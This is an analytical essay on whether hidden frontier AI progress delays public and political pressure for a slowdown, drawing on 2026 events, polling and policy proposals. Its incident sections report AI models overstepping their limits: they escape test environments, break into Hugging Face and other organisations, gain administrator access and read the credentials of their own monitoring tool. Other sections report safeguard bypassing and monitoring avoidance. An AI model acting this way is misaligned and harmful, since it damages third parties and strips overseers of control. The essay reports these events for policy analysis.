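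The results of late 2026 were much harder to discount. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which had solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. In *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), Mowshowitz noted that the model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9%. That figure is useful because companies usually announce what a model has solved without mentioning how often it failed.

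The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, by an Anthropic mathematician working with an unreleased Claude model, followed in November.

Mathematics reveals a hidden model's ability unusually well, because anyone with the right training can check a proof without using the model or trusting the company. A computer can also check a proof if it is written as code. The Xena Project, a group that promotes computer-checked mathematics, found such code in about 45% of OpenAI's papers. Outsiders have no comparable way to check a company's statement that its internal model is good at managing projects or running experiments.

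Most people, however, need somebody to explain why a proof matters. The people most likely to respond already follow AI closely, such as Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster known for long interviews with AI researchers. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best human experts, at least the better part of a decade away. On 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel instead predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

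Patel's reversal clearly shows that results can change an informed person's forecast even when the model behind many of them is not on sale. It is weaker evidence about voters, few of whom had a forecast to revise. Such results may still reach voters through commentators with large audiences, but with some delay and probably less force than a product has, because a new theorem does not obviously threaten anyone's job or raise their electricity bill.

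The public also learns little from the announcements about how a model behaves. A company that publishes a proof doesn't have to mention whether the model cheated on other tasks, ignored instructions or was expensive to run. The company also chooses what to announce and when, so a month without announcements may mean only that it had nothing it wanted to publish.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In early 2026 Anthropic trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it then declined to sell to the public. Early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), staff therefore spent 24 hours reviewing its behaviour before allowing widespread internal use, a precaution the company had never taken. An early version became available to employees on 24 February. Testing showed that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws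 in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

The public first heard about the model by accident, after Anthropic misconfigured its website's content management system and left draft documents about the model accessible. On 26 March, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* that Anthropic had responded to Fortune's questions about the documents by acknowledging that it was testing the new model with early-access customers and describing the model as a "step change".

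Anthropic officially announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. It published the system card and said it would not make the model generally available, largely because the model's skills could help attackers as well as defenders. It gave access to about 50 partners that maintain important software, under terms that allowed only cybersecurity work, and called this release Project Glasswing.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who could use a model of this class |
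|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Internal deployment of an early version | Anthropic staff |
| 26 March | Leak, and confirmation by Anthropic | Staff and some early-access customers |
| 7 April | Official announcement and system card | Staff and about 50 partners |
| 2 June | Expansion of Project Glasswing | About 150 more organisations, once they met security requirements |
| 9 June | Launch of Claude Fable 5 | The general public, with safeguards |

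Published accounts give different lengths for the hidden period because they count to different events. Shlegeris estimated about a month between internal deployment and the publication of test results. The leak came 30 days after deployment, but Anthropic published the results 12 days after the leak. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, gives at least six weeks, and exactly six weeks passed between deployment on 24 February and publication on 7 April.

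Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) puts the time between the decision to withhold Mythos Preview and the launch of Fable 5 at less than three months. The interval was nine weeks. Counting from internal deployment, the public waited 15 weeks for a model of this class. Fable 5 was a newer model, though, so Mythos Preview itself has no public release date.

During the first month, people outside the company had little chance of knowing that the model existed. Anthropic's most recent risk report, from February, covered no model more capable than Claude Opus 4.6. After the announcement, the public had plenty of information, including a system card of more than 200 pages. On 22 May, in an update titled *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software. The bottleneck had become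 how many flaws people could check and repair.

The government paid attention too. Transformer headlined its account of the White House's response *Government control of AI has begun*. Platformer wrote of a "doomer moment" in an administration whose officials had commonly thought AI's capabilities were greatly exaggerated. Anthropic worked with the government on expanding Project Glasswing and launching Mythos 5. In June, US export controls forced the company to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and it restored them on 1 July with a stronger classifier, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026).

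After Anthropic announced the model, withholding it did more to publicize its capability than to hide it. Companies praise every new model, so praise alone is weak evidence that a model is capable. Praise is more believable when the company also turns away customers, because doing so gives up revenue.

However, Anthropic may not have given up much. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model Claude Mythos* quotes leaked drafts in which the company called the model "very expensive for us to serve" and planned to make it much more efficient before any general release. Fable 5 later cost less than half as much to use as Mythos Preview. A sceptic could reasonably suspect that Anthropic could not yet sell the model widely and presented this as a decision made on principle. Expense and danger could both have been reasons to hold the model back, and the flaws that partners found are good evidence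 that the danger was real.

The publicity was also lopsided, centring on hacking, which is easy to explain and which partners could confirm. In the same system card, Anthropic reported that the model's gains were above its previous trend. It concluded that AI-accelerated research was not the cause and that the model could not compress two years of progress into one, but it held this conclusion with less confidence than for any earlier model. These findings were at least as important as the software flaws for judging how fast AI was advancing, and much harder for outsiders to test.

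The case weakens the idea that a political response has to wait for public release. Officials could react when Anthropic announced the model, after six weeks, even though a comparable product took 15 weeks to reach the public.

But Anthropic had a particular reason to announce Mythos Preview. Its partners could not repair their software without access to the model, and a programme with dozens of large organisations is hard to keep quiet. A company that holds back a model because the model is good at AI research needs no such partners, and publicity might help its rivals. The models that Mills described in November as far more powerful than anything public became known through employees who spoke anonymously to a journalist.

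## How accidents with unreleased models come to light

A company can decide when to announce a model, but it has less control over when an accident becomes public, especially if the accident harms somebody else. In July 2026 OpenAI had to explain why a model the public had never heard of had broken into another company's systems. Much of what outsiders know about accidents with unreleased models comes from that case or the searches for similar cases that followed.

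### Why internal accidents might stay hidden

Few people are in a position to notice problems with internal systems. Only a small number of OpenAI's staff, for example, used the research model involved in the July incident. Problems with public products, by contrast, can end up in court. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reported that on 14 October a group of US state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

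Employees may see an internal accident, but the logs that would prove what happened belong to the company. Outside testers also depend on the company's goodwill. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, former METR researcher Lawrence Chan says companies give access to private models voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side."

On the other hand, internal models are probably more likely to cause an accident. They are often stronger than public ones, and companies switch off safeguards during some tests to measure a model's full capability. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, wrote after the July breach that a "smart misaligned model" would already cause harm during training or internal testing. OpenAI later found that, on the hacking test involved in the breach, its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they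 ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT.

The number of accidents the public hears about is the number that happen multiplied by the share that become known, and the third premise concerns only the share. If a test run without safeguards is a hundred times as likely to go wrong as an ordinary session, incident exposure could be a hundred times lower for internal systems and the public would still hear of as many accidents per test run as per public session. The hundredfold figure comes from one unusually hard test, and people start far more public sessions than companies start test runs, so it isn't enough to determine which kind of system produces more known accidents. But it does mean that low exposure alone won't keep internal accidents out of the news.

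### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. While OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, the models got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test. The dates below come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report OpenAI published with it.

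| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who outside OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent exchanging messages with others, and agents reaching the internet, without permission | Apparently nobody |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided that the test could continue | Apparently nobody |
| 5 July | Security staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service, and shut it down | The software's maker, which OpenAI told about a flaw the next day |
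| 11–13 July | The models broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face, within days |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an unidentified AI system | The public, but nobody knew the source |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its own models with the attack | Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI admitted its involvement | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI published its technical report | The public, which now learned of the missed warnings |

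The OpenAI leaders who handled the 5 July compromise did not know about the message board that another team had noticed in May, or understand the significance of the agents' communication. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet a day later. The company conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response."

OpenAI also controlled how quickly the remaining details became public. In its admission of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) blamed GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", which sounded like a forthcoming product. A week later, the company said the second model was an internal research prototype that it had never meant to release. In the July 21 admission, OpenAI also credited its security team with discovering the activity and did not mention the signs from May, June and early July.

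By late July, Hugging Face had published a 23-page account, while OpenAI had added seven bullet points to its original post. Fortune (2026) reported that security researchers and executives were pressing OpenAI hard to publish more. Five weeks after the admission, OpenAI published a technical report that named the internal-only model as the main actor, with GPT-5.6 Sol in a smaller role. This research model was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents.

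### What the public would have learned without a victim

The breach became public because Hugging Face detected it, investigated it and published its findings within days. Its staff used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events and reported it to the police. They did all this without knowing whose model was responsible.

OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, asking whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later the two companies compared their findings and saw that they had traced some of the same stolen credentials. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. OpenAI told Hugging Face promptly once it understood what had happened, but by then Hugging Face had evidence that might have led it to identify OpenAI as the source of the attack anyway.

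A separate section of the technical report describes what the agents did to OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July they gained administrator-level access to part of its cloud infrastructure. They could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the tool that monitored the agents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The same day, a different internal model used material left behind by earlier agents to give itself administrator access again. OpenAI wrote that it included this activity to give a more complete account, although the activity played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

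An alert about the activity of 19 July started OpenAI's investigation, so the company would probably have found the damage even if Hugging Face had noticed nothing. It is much less certain that OpenAI would have told anyone. The best guide to what it would have done is the compromise of 5 July, which was also serious but stayed inside the company. OpenAI repaired the service, privately told the software's maker about the flaw and resumed testing two days later. The public got a full account after seven weeks, in a report that OpenAI wrote because of the Hugging Face incident.

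OpenAI has volunteered unflattering findings about an internal model on another occasion, so it would not necessarily have kept quiet about this one. But companies usually describe a model's faults in the documents they publish at its launch, and this model was never going to be launched.

Outside checks on the internal damage were also limited. METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's report, but Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That week included many of the key events, but not the warnings of May and June or the compromises of 5 and 19 July. For those, the public depends largely on OpenAI's own account.

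### One disclosure led to others

After OpenAI's admission, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its test runs for signs that Claude had reached the internet. It found three cases in which a model had then broken into another organisation's systems, and published them on 30 July. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that one of the three cases involved an internal research model that Anthropic did not intend for general release.

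These cases also had outside victims, but according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the break-ins had gone undetected since earlier in the year. A victim can bring an accident to light only if it notices the intrusion, records enough evidence to investigate it and is willing to publish. Hugging Face is an AI company with its own AI-based detection system, and most organisations are less well prepared.

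In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth break-in, carried out by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January. The first search had left out the test records that showed it, and staff found them in August while collecting material for METR. The public learned of this break-in more than six months after it happened, whereas Hugging Face reported its own break-in three days after it ended. The same outside partner built the tests in all four cases, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, which suggests a shared weakness in how the companies had set up the tests.

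Meta reported a similar attack by one of its models a few days after Anthropic's first disclosure, according to Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control*. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported 19 more unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The institute could report these without waiting for a victim or for the developers to search their records, so independent testing is a useful way to learn about accidents with models that outsiders are allowed to test.

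This sequence supports the third premise, since several of the accidents had stayed hidden until one victim spoke up. It also makes the premise hard to quantify, because nobody can calculate what share of internal accidents becomes known without knowing how many are still hidden. Some of the accidents reported in August were months old, so the burst of reports doesn't mean that models became more dangerous that month.

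### Which official actions the breach caused

OpenAI responded first, stopping all training and use of the research model and models derived from it on 25 July, four days after its admission. It also delayed training runs for its frontier models. Governments took longer, and the strength of the evidence that they were responding to the breach varies a good deal.

On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed that the European Commission was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked outside organisations. The Commission's AI Office had found the documents both companies published voluntarily insufficient and had sent them requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Officials also wanted to know whether the models had attacked any organisations based in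 the EU.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent questions and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The companies could face fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. However, lawyers dispute whether the EU's AI Act covers these cases, because it exempts research and OpenAI never put the main model on the market. More than four months after the admission, the Commission had not opened a formal case.

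Some American states also acted on the breach directly. Fifteen told OpenAI to preserve its documents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Weeks later, in late August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company as part of an investigation. A public interest law group sued OpenAI over the breach on 29 September.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, is a less clear case. It confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. But Walker (2026) reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that the investigation had begun before OpenAI's admission in July, so the admission can't have started it.

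The breach may still have influenced what the FTC asked for. On 14 October the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI subpoenas, each more than 50 pages, for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. Curi describes the subpoenas as one of several steps the Trump administration took after unreleased models had hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests. According to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, the FTC confirmed the subpoenas but declined to comment further.

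The agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had also accused AI companies of trying to panic Americans into supporting rules that would shut out smaller competitors. An official with that view could want to investigate the companies for reasons largely unrelated to what their models did to Hugging Face.

Members of Congress likewise used the breach to support a bill they had already drafted. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the breach as an example. The bill would require large developers to be able to slow or shut down their most powerful models on a government order. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the draft was dated 13 July, three days before the attack became public.

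### Leaks and the companies' own reports

Other problems came to light because people talked to the press. On 26 September, Mills reported in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were examining tens of thousands of cases in which models had done something an outside evaluator would consider problematic. These included bypassing safeguards, escaping test environments and trying to avoid monitoring. Some cases came from internal testing and others from real-world use, and many were not yet public.

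The number is alarming but hard to interpret. The same unnamed sources said that it includes both failed and successful attempts, that some tests were designed to provoke bad behaviour, and that most of the cases had caused no known harm. The companies also run a huge number of tests. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported that the model tried to escape in 1.5% of runs of a test it could not otherwise solve. At that rate, about 670,000 runs would produce 10,000 incidents. By comparison, Anthropic's first search found three actual break-ins at outside organisations among 141,006 runs, or one in 47,000.

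Even so, two days after Mills's article on the leak appeared, Florida's attorney general cited it when asking a court for a temporary injunction against OpenAI. The state did not have to wait for the companies to finish their reviews or for a victim to come forward. Officials can evidently act on testimony about internal problems if someone is willing to leak it.

System cards are slower but more precise, because a company can state how often a behaviour occurred and under what conditions. But the company also designs the tests, decides which results to include and normally publishes only when it releases a model. The 1.5% figure, for example, became public because Anthropic was launching Opus 5.5.

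On 28 September, according to Walker, OpenAI said it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, then its latest model, following poor results in safety tests.

The public therefore learned of safety problems in a model it had never been able to use. But GPT-6.1 Astra was a planned product, and customers would probably have asked what had happened to it. A company can shut down a research model it never meant to sell without having to explain its absence.

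## What has moved voters, officials and company staff

The argument's second premise is that political opposition to AI responds to what people see. In 2026, Americans saw new AI products, accidents and data centres going up near their homes, and pollsters repeatedly asked them about AI. The poll results only partly support the premise. Much of the opposition is about electricity bills and jobs, which people can judge without knowing how capable the best models are. Meanwhile, some of the most forceful calls for a slowdown came from people who work with unreleased models.

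### Two theories of political attention

In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" for a crisis, symbol or personal experience that draws officials' attention to a problem. Birkland's *After Disaster*, a 1997 study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, narrowed the term so that researchers could measure it. Under the narrower definition, quoted in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), a potential focusing event is sudden and fairly rare. It harms a particular place or community, or reveals that harm is possible, and it is "known to policy makers and the public virtually simultaneously."

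When progress is hidden, the last of these conditions isn't met. Staff learn of an internal accident first, officials may hear of it later, and the public may never hear of it. The theory therefore predicts long quiet periods followed by a sharp reaction when something becomes public. The size of that reaction would depend more on the event than on how capable the models have become. Secrecy might even make the reaction stronger. DeLeo and colleagues note that suddenness consistently makes events more influential, and an accident that insiders saw coming for weeks can look sudden to everyone else.

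AI may also become dangerous without any single dramatic event. DeLeo and colleagues argue that COVID-19 was not a focusing event in Birkland's sense, because it developed over months and experts had expected something like it. Officials usually learn about slow problems like this from indicators, such as rising case counts. The capability of AI companies' internal models also grows gradually, but the companies hold most of the indicators.

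Even a well-publicised disaster may not change the law. School shootings attract great attention but often lead to no new policy, whereas the Exxon Valdez oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, looks for an event's effects over the following two years. By that standard, it is much too early to judge the political effect of the Hugging Face breach.

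The other, older theory is the five-stage "issue-attention cycle" that Downs (1972) describes in *Up and Down with Ecology*. In the first stage, only experts and interest groups worry about a problem. In the second, a dramatic series of events causes "alarmed discovery", and the public is briefly confident that society can fix the problem. In the third, people realise what they would have to give up for a solution. Interest declines in the fourth, and in the fifth the problem gets only occasional attention, although agencies and programmes that the government set up when interest was highest usually survive.

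Downs thought conditions are usually far worse in the first stage, before the public takes an interest, than they are once it does. If AI capability grows without the public seeing it, that stage should last longer. But Downs also thought attention rises and falls largely because of news coverage and boredom, and only loosely follows changes in the problem. If so, people could know exactly what the most advanced AI can do and still lose interest in it.

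According to Downs, the problems that fade from public attention generally hurt a minority, result from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful group, and have stopped being exciting. Electricity bills reach nearly every household, so by his reasoning anger about them should last longer than alarm about a model that few people have used.

*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), which tested Downs's theory, found that organisational activity in government peaked with public concern or immediately after it. If AI follows this pattern, whatever delays public concern will delay most official action too.

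### What Americans tell pollsters

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. In a poll of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC Center, which is run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% held this view, with a margin of error of 2.9 points (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The share was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. The table compares this poll with two earlier ones on the same subject, from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and YouGov (2026), and with two polls on how worried people are about AI, from Pew Research Center (2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

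| Pollster and date in 2026 | What it asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, 17–23 February | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
| YouGov, 9–11 May | Is the pace of AI development too fast, too slow or about right? | 71% too fast, 27% about right, 2% too slow |
| Pew, 22–28 June | Does the increased use of AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | 52% more concerned, 37% equally both, 9% more excited |
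| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | Is AI technology in the US developing too fast, too slow or about right? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac, published 30 September | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 14% not so, 11% not at all |

The wording in the table is a paraphrase, and wording affects the results. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five recent surveys and found that many people choose a middle answer when a pollster offers one. But in every survey, more people were negative about AI than positive.

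Pew has asked its question about concern and excitement since 2021, so it offers the best evidence on timing. The share of people who were more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, then jumped to 52% in 2023 as ChatGPT spread. This supports the idea that people react to products they can see. But over the next three years the share stayed between 50% and 52%, while both public and internal models improved greatly. Concern kept rising only among adults under 30.

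People seem to respond more to a new kind of technology than to each improvement in it, as in their different reactions to ChatGPT and GPT-5. If that is right, holding back a slightly better chatbot delays very little opposition, but holding back a model that can do something people have never seen, such as run a business by itself, could delay a great deal of it.

General attitudes toward AI barely changed between March and September 2026, even though in that time Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and industry leaders publicly called for a slowdown. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives, about the same as in March.

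The polls on the pace of AI don't show a jump either. Pew's February poll let people say they were not sure, and 75% of those who expressed a view said AI was advancing too quickly. The figure was 71% in YouGov's May poll and 65% in AP-NORC's late September poll. Different samples and wording could easily account for the decline, so it doesn't mean that people had become calmer.

Fear that AI will end humanity grew among liberals but not conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals with this worry rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. A separate YouGov poll that month, described in *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very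 serious. Liberals and conservatives could use the same products and read about the same accidents, so something besides visibility must explain why only liberals became more worried, perhaps the position of the politicians each group trusts.

The importance people attach to AI has changed more than their opinion of it. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reports Navigator Research polling, published on 17 September, that found the share of respondents naming AI as a policy priority had more than doubled since December, to 16%. That was still far behind the cost of living and jobs. AI's favourability had also dropped sharply, though most respondents reported using it at least once a day.

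This pattern fits the theory of focusing events fairly well, because such events can move problems up the agenda without changing anyone's mind. But nine months is a long time, and local arguments about data centres could explain the rise as easily as accidents with unreleased models.

### Support that was already there

Voters already wanted AI regulation before the summer's accidents. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) draws on a survey from 10–11 June, about six weeks before OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach. When voters had to choose between policies for advanced AI, they preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative offered, and the results were similar across parties and age groups.

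By late September, 86% of respondents to Quinnipiac's poll supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if this slowed development. 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

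People can give such answers without giving anything up. Support can fall quickly when a question includes a price. In a Politico poll cited in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 37% of respondents would support a new data centre in their area, but only 23% would if it added $5 to their monthly energy bill, and 12% if it added $50. Here the price reduced support for data centres, but a slowdown would have drawbacks too, such as later medical advances or a smaller lead over China. Support for it might also fall once people noticed them, as in Downs's third stage.

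Polls like these can't establish whether learning about the frontier makes people want regulation. That would take a survey experiment in which a pollster tells a random half of the sample what unreleased models can do, or when experts expect AI to outperform people, and tells the other half nothing. With random assignment, any large difference in support for regulation would be an effect of the information. The AI Policy Institute's survey varied the policies on offer, which helps in judging how firm people's preferences are but not in finding out what caused them.

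A small effect would be hard to detect. If AP-NORC had split its sample in half for such a test, the margin of error on the difference between the halves would have been about six points. Support for safety standards is also already so high that information could not raise it much. A better experiment would measure whether information makes people care more about the issue, for example enough to change their vote or write to a representative. Without such evidence, the causal part of the second premise rests mainly on the timing of the jump Pew recorded in 2023, when many other things were also happening.

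### Bills, jobs and children

The best-organised opposition targets data centres. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports a Gallup poll from the spring in which seven in ten Americans opposed building one locally, with 48% of all Americans strongly opposed. The Politico poll found only 28% opposed, but about a third of its respondents took neither side.

People oppose AI data centres mostly for practical reasons. In a March Quinnipiac poll of 1,397 adults, summarised by Texas Scorecard (2026), 65% opposed having one in their community. Of those opposed, 72% cited electricity costs and 64% cited water use. In Politico's poll, 29% of respondents named higher electricity costs as their greatest concern, compared with 24% for blackouts and 21% for lost jobs.

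Worry about jobs is also widespread, and people can have it without knowing about Anthropic's internal models. In a Gallup poll (2026), 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% a year earlier. The rise was steepest among people aged 18 to 29, from 62% to 75%. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) quotes a Minnesota truck driver who can picture self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate all day and night.

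On 3 November 2026 voters could act on some of these concerns. CNBC counted 41 local ballot measures on data centres in ten states, most of them meant to restrict construction, and voters sided against the data centres in nearly every one, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) lists utility bills, water use and air pollution among the opponents' reasons.

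The Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in elections held the same day, but those results are harder to interpret. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, describes AI as a newly prominent issue. Candidates of both parties campaigned on lost jobs, utility bills and children's use of chatbots, and the firm expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas.

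Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) is more cautious about the voters, concluding that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly, and groups favouring AI safety did well. Transformer therefore thinks strong legislation has become much more likely, though it would still need President Trump's signature.

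Transformer's reading fits the polls better. If only 16% of people name AI as a priority, few are likely to choose a member of Congress because of it. Neither party has a clear advantage on the issue either. In AP-NORC's poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. WilmerHale's forecast about Congress could still come true, since politicians can take up an issue because they expect it to matter at the next election.

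### Whether local opposition can slow the frontier

The visibility gap applies much less to data centres than to models. A company can train a model in secret and never sell it, but the data centre it uses still needs land, permits, water and a connection to the grid. Neighbours can object to the building before the company has trained anything in it. The fourth premise, that the trigger fires late, therefore does not apply to this part of the backlash.

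However, people who oppose a data centre for its effect on their bills are reacting to the amount of computing. Their opposition would be equally strong whether the building served a weak chatbot or a system that could replace AI researchers, and it would not grow if companies got far better models from the same number of chips.

A local ban also has a limited effect on AI development. Existing data centres keep running, and a developer that one town rejects can try another town, state or country. Enough rejections would make construction slower and more expensive, and eventually reduce the growth in computing power. That would slow frontier development somewhat, since researchers need chips to train models and test ideas.

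Opposition to data centres could widen the visibility gap, depending on how companies chose to ration the chips they had. They could cut back research, or they could serve customers with smaller models, raise prices and keep the best chips for their own staff. The second choice would slow the spread of AI products more than the advance of the technology, so the public would fall further behind the frontier.

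If a government could block training runs, the data centre's location would not matter. A rule against using a new model internally to build its successor would apply even if the company never released the model. None of the local measures gives anyone these powers.

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to halt "advanced" AI development until a new federal body had set safety rules, and to ban systems that surpass human cognition and can resist attempts to shut them down. More than two-thirds of voters supported the idea in a Data for Progress survey of over 1,300 likely voters, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. Industry whistleblowers were in the news at the time, so the bill may have been prompted more by testimony about frontier AI than by electricity bills.

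### People who can already see the frontier

Some people learn what the best models can do before those models are released. Employees use them, executives decide whether to sell them, and officials get advance information about some of them. If these people bring about the slowdown, it hardly matters what the public can see. This is the most serious objection to the argument that hidden progress delays a slowdown, and a good deal of evidence supports it.

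On 28 July 2026, AI company employees published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the first 1,134 signatories worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta and included chief executives and chief scientists. The software developer Simon Willison later counted 1,324 signatories, including Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

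The employees' open letter did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that it calls for neither a stop nor a pause. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* describes it as a request to prepare mechanisms for future coordination. Mowshowitz also thinks the letter proves that many employees expect automated AI research to accelerate soon and are terrified of what might follow.

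The signatories wanted the government involved because of competition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each has a reason not to. A company that slowed down alone would lose its lead and might not make the world any safer. The day after the letter appeared, Altman said he too had discussed the "need" to slow AI development.

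It isn't certain that hidden capability prompted the letter. Axios credits a summer of "extraordinary yet unsettling leaps" in what AI could do, but employees could also have been reacting to a public accident, the Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI had admitted its part only a week before the letter. Still, the letter was about automated AI research, which happens almost entirely inside the companies and hardly features in the polls. What the signatories had seen at work explains that focus more easily than the breach does.

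Amodei went further in September, when he called for a slowdown, with support from Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In November he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines legislation for frontier companies. The legislation would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the companies, and it would let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

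David Sacks, who advises President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself, usually at the expense of competitors or the public. The suspicion is reasonable because a large company can afford testing and compliance staff more easily than a small one, and a rule that slows everyone may help the current leaders stay ahead.

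The accusation fits the waiting period less well, because the waiting period would most restrict companies with a very strong internal model and a lot of automated research, as Anthropic appears to have. Sacks's charge is also about Amodei's motives, and a rule that serves a company's interests can still reduce a real danger. Congress could address part of the problem by exempting smaller developers, since the plan is meant for frontier companies.

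Some staff favor a stronger slowdown than Amodei does. Mills reported in November that researchers had found no technical solution for controlling the most advanced models. Some insiders believed the problem was fixable, while others thought companies should stop training new models entirely. Many feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety. So even people who see the same frontier models disagree about when to slow down.

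### Limits on release and limits on development

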